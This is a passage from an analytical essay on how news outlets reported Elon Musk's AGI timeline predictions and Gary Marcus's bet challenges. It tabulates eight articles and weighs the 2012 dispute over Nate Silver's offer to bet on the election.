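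Musk's prediction was less definite than the headlines. Slashdot's *Musk Predicts AI Will Overtake Human Intelligence Next Year*, an extract from a news report, included the condition that the supply of electricity and hardware could keep up. HeraldLIVE (2024), a South African news site, reported that when Musk was asked in the same interview when AGI would arrive, in the sense of AI smarter than the smartest human, he said "it's probably next year, within two years". That gave him until at least April 2026. Marcus's offer ended in December 2025 and made no exception for a shortage of power or chips. On a strict reading of "smarter", Musk's prediction would still have been wrong a few months later. But he could have believed everything he said in the interview and still thought the deadline too early for an even bet, and people who saw only "next year" in a headline could not have known that.

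At least one outlet sought a second opinion. PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate* quoted Yigit Ihlamur, an AI researcher who runs an AI investment firm, as saying "Elon is right." Ihlamur added that AI would be smarter than people in more areas, "but not all areas". On Marcus's reading of the prediction, Musk would have lost the bet if people had stayed ahead in even one area. Ihlamur was therefore agreeing with a weaker claim than the one Marcus wanted to bet on, and he also had a commercial interest in AI.

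### How the offer changed in the retelling

The Argentine business newspaper El Cronista presented the 2024 offers as a secret plan to destroy Musk, although Marcus had made his in an open letter. It described the challengers as a group of millionaires and wrote that they "apuestan millones" ("are betting millions"), when nobody had accepted a bet. It also reported that Marcus had promised the scientific community $1 million for refuting his predictions. Entrants risk no money to try for a prize like that, whereas Musk would have had to risk $1 million of his own to accept Marcus's bet. The article's text correctly gave Hankejh's offer as $10 million, but its web address gave it as 10,000 million.

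Months later, when Musk was about to lead the US government's efficiency department, El Cronista reported the offers again as if they were new. It called Marcus the chief executive of Geometric Intelligence, though it later said that Uber had bought the company in 2016. The article usefully included Marcus's complaint, from the Business Insider interview, that the technology industry had broken many promises with almost no accountability. But it gave no test for deciding who had won, which would have made it hard for readers to hold anyone to account.

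Reporters also garbled the predictions. Musk had guessed that the combined computing of all AI would exceed that of all humans in five years, but Morris reported this as AI being smarter than every human on earth. On 31 August 2026, *إيلون ماسك* (2026), by the Arabic-language news agency وكالة خبر للأنباء, reported Musk's forecast that AI would surpass people at digital tasks by the end of the following year. The headline gave the forecast year as 2025, which had already ended.

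### Marcus's complaint in September 2026

Two days after that forecast, Marcus accused the media of reporting Musk's predictions in what he calls "CEO said a thing" style, without questioning them. His main example was an item in The Information, a technology news site, on Musk's prediction of a billion humanoid robots, each five times as productive as a person. The Information explained why Musk wanted to build the robots, but Marcus thought it should also have looked at Musk's record on dates and asked why his errors so often favor his share price. Marcus wrote that mainstream technology reporters seldom ask such questions, though political reporters ask them all the time.

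凤凰网's *马斯克：明年底AI通吃数字领域工作 人类将无法与AI竞争软件开发* (2026) summarised remarks Musk made by video link to a G20 meeting in North Carolina. He predicted a billion robots in ten years, AI that beats human programmers as thoroughly as chess software beats grandmasters, and a world economy 20% to 30% larger. The article did not question these claims or check the arithmetic. A billion robots in ten years means an average of 100 million a year, which is more than the world's annual car production. Musk also said the robots would together outproduce all of humanity. If each produced five times as much as a person, they would match the output of five billion people, which is more than the world's workforce but well short of its population.

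The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal did slightly better. Its *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) noted that Musk had made aggressive predictions before, but did not name one or say how it had turned out. It also softened the claim. Musk had written that AI would be superhuman at "anything digital", but the article began by saying that AI would "match or exceed" people in nearly every category of digital work. A bet on the second version would be much easier for Musk to win. The article also listed fields, such as law and accounting, that a summary circulating on X said Musk had named. The post that Marcus reproduced names no fields.

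Three weeks later the same newspaper did review Musk's record. By then he had written that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, sensibly pointed out that nobody knows what it means to beat a field, and listed his earlier forecasts as evidence that his timeline "keeps shrinking". It did shrink between 2017, when he expected AI to outdo people at everything by about 2030 to 2040, and 2024, when he said AI would be smarter than any individual by the end of 2025. But in January 2026 he gave the end of 2026 as a possible date. Mehta described this as moving the date forward again, although it was a year later than the previous one. Since 2024 Musk has kept the milestone roughly one or two years away, postponing the date as each one approached. The forecasts Mehta listed therefore support Marcus's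 criticism, which is nearly the opposite of her conclusion.

Marcus's complaint is too broad to describe the whole period. Morris had made both checks that Marcus asks for, and The Next Web had mocked Musk at length. Marcus himself named two journalists who had recently challenged executives in person. Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist challenged Musk in an interview, and Ronan Farrow challenged OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for The New Yorker.

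Marcus's criticism of Alex Heath's TIME interview with Altman is a weaker example. Altman told Heath that a year earlier he had not thought OpenAI was on a short-term path to superintelligence. Marcus objected that 13 months earlier Altman had been saying GPT-5 could do anything a PhD could. But a system as good as someone with a doctorate is not superintelligent, so the two statements are consistent. Heath might still usefully have asked about the earlier boast.

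### What the challenges changed

The table compares eight articles on Musk's predictions. An expert counts as independent if they took no part in the prediction or the challenge and the article quotes them on whether the prediction is plausible.

| Article | Date | Headline about | Terms of the bet | Musk's past forecasts | Independent expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | About 1 June 2022 | Claim | In part | None | None |
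| Wadhwa and Marcus | 3 June 2022 | Bet | In full | Self-driving taxis | None |
| The Next Web | 3 June 2022 | Bet | In full | Several | None |
| Morris | 9 April 2024 | Claim | No bet mentioned | Several | None |
| El Cronista | Undated | Challengers | Wrong | None | None |
| El Cronista | About the end of 2024 | Challengers | Sums only | No examples | None |
| Free Press Journal | 31 August 2026 | Claim | No bet mentioned | No examples | None |
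| 凤凰网 | 2 September 2026 | Claim | No bet mentioned | None | None |

These articles came from web searches for Musk's predictions and Marcus's offers. They are not a representative sample, so percentages calculated from the table would be misleading. Searches for Marcus's name are more likely to return articles that mention the bet, and the table leaves out subscription outlets such as the Wall Street Journal and The Information.

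The challenges gave reporters a conflict, a large round number and a second person to quote, but that person was nearly always Marcus. He is a knowledgeable critic, but he was offering to bet on the outcome, so an article that quotes only him and Musk has no disinterested source. A bet may even make reporters feel less need to call an outside expert, because the story already seems to have two sides.

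The clearest benefit of the challenge was that it gave the Wall Street Journal a yes-or-no question to ask, "Will he take the bet?" A spokesman can answer that more easily than a question about the nature of intelligence, but the newspaper got no reply.

The evidence doesn't show whether the challenges made coverage more sceptical, because there is no comparison group. Morris was sceptical without the bet, and VentureBeat mentioned the bet without checking any forecasts. Researchers could compare reports of Musk's April 2024 interview from before and after Marcus's offer became known, preferably from the same outlets, and count how many mention Musk's missed dates. Comparing different years would be less reliable, because Marcus tends to challenge the boldest predictions, which reporters might doubt anyway, and because Musk had more missed dates to list in 2026 than in 2022.

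More scepticism would not always have made the coverage more accurate. The Next Web was the most scornful of the eight, but its scorn for the 2029 date now looks mistaken, since Musk is likely to have won that bet. Morris's doubts about 2025, however, were justified. The Next Web also usefully preserved Marcus's original terms.

### Whether journalists should bet

If challenges from outside do little to improve coverage, journalists could bet on their own forecasts. Nate Silver offered to do so in 2012, when his election blog appeared in the New York Times. Joe Scarborough, a television host and former Republican congressman, had called the presidential race a toss-up and said anyone who thought otherwise was a joke. Silver's model gave Barack Obama about an 80% chance. Rieder (2012), in *Score This One for Nate Silver*, quotes Silver's reply on Twitter, which began, "If you think it's a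 toss-up, let's bet." Under the terms Silver proposed, Scarborough would give $1,000 to the Red Cross if Obama won, and Silver would give the same if Mitt Romney won.

This was an odd bet, because neither man could win any money. If the race really was a toss-up, Scarborough would have paid $500 on average, while Silver expected to pay only about $200. Mediaite's *NY Times’ Public Editor Deems Nate Silver’s Wager On Obama Win ‘Inappropriate’* reports that Scarborough suggested they both simply donate $1,000 to storm relief at once. By his own estimate of the odds, that would have cost him twice as much as the bet, so he can't have preferred it to save money. But because the donation didn't depend on the election, it revealed nothing about what he believed. Silver doubled his offer to $2,000. Obama won five days after the challenge, so Silver would have won the bet.

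In *Under Attack, Nate Silver Picks the Wrong Defense* (2012), Margaret Sullivan, the public editor of *The New York Times*, accepted Silver's point that a close popular vote is compatible with a high chance of victory. But she objected that his offer to bet helped critics who wanted to portray him as a partisan trying to sway the result, and that it was inappropriate for someone the public saw as a Times journalist. Silver told her the offer was "half playful and half serious" and that he stood to gain nothing. Philip Corbett, the standards editor, said he would not want betting to become newsroom practice, though he thought Silver's position as a blogger was a mitigating factor.

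Rieder, who edited the American Journalism Review, asked why backing a prediction with cash should be any more partisan than making it. He argued that Silver had little reason to let ideology distort his numbers because his reputation already depended on the result. Sullivan had also written that by joining the Times, Silver gave up the right to act as a free agent. Talking Points Memo's *Sorry, Margaret, You Need to Get Out More* called that assumption almost demonstrably false. On Marginal Revolution, Alex Tabarrok wanted the Times to require its pundits to bet.

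Columbia Journalism Review's *Audit Notes* (2012) judged Sullivan probably right about the bet but called the whole affair "a tempest in a teapot". In a longer piece for the same magazine, Dean Starkman read her objection as an attempt to redraw the newspaper's boundaries as outside bloggers were blurring them. He thought a rough consensus had formed that columnists should not make a habit of betting. He also wrote that Silver "makes a light-hearted bet" with Scarborough, although Scarborough had not accepted the offer.

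Sullivan's worry was fairly weak for an election. Silver could hardly have changed the result to save $1,000, and nobody would need his opinion to know who had won. The worry is stronger for AGI, where bets run for years and depend on judgement. A reporter who had bet against AGI by 2029 would have a reason to play down each advance, and the judges might well read that reporter's articles before deciding. Marcus is already in a similar position as a commentator. He gave his "approximately zero" score in the September 2026 article that criticised the press. He mentioned Miles Brundage and linked to the terms, but did not say there that the two had a bet on the answer.
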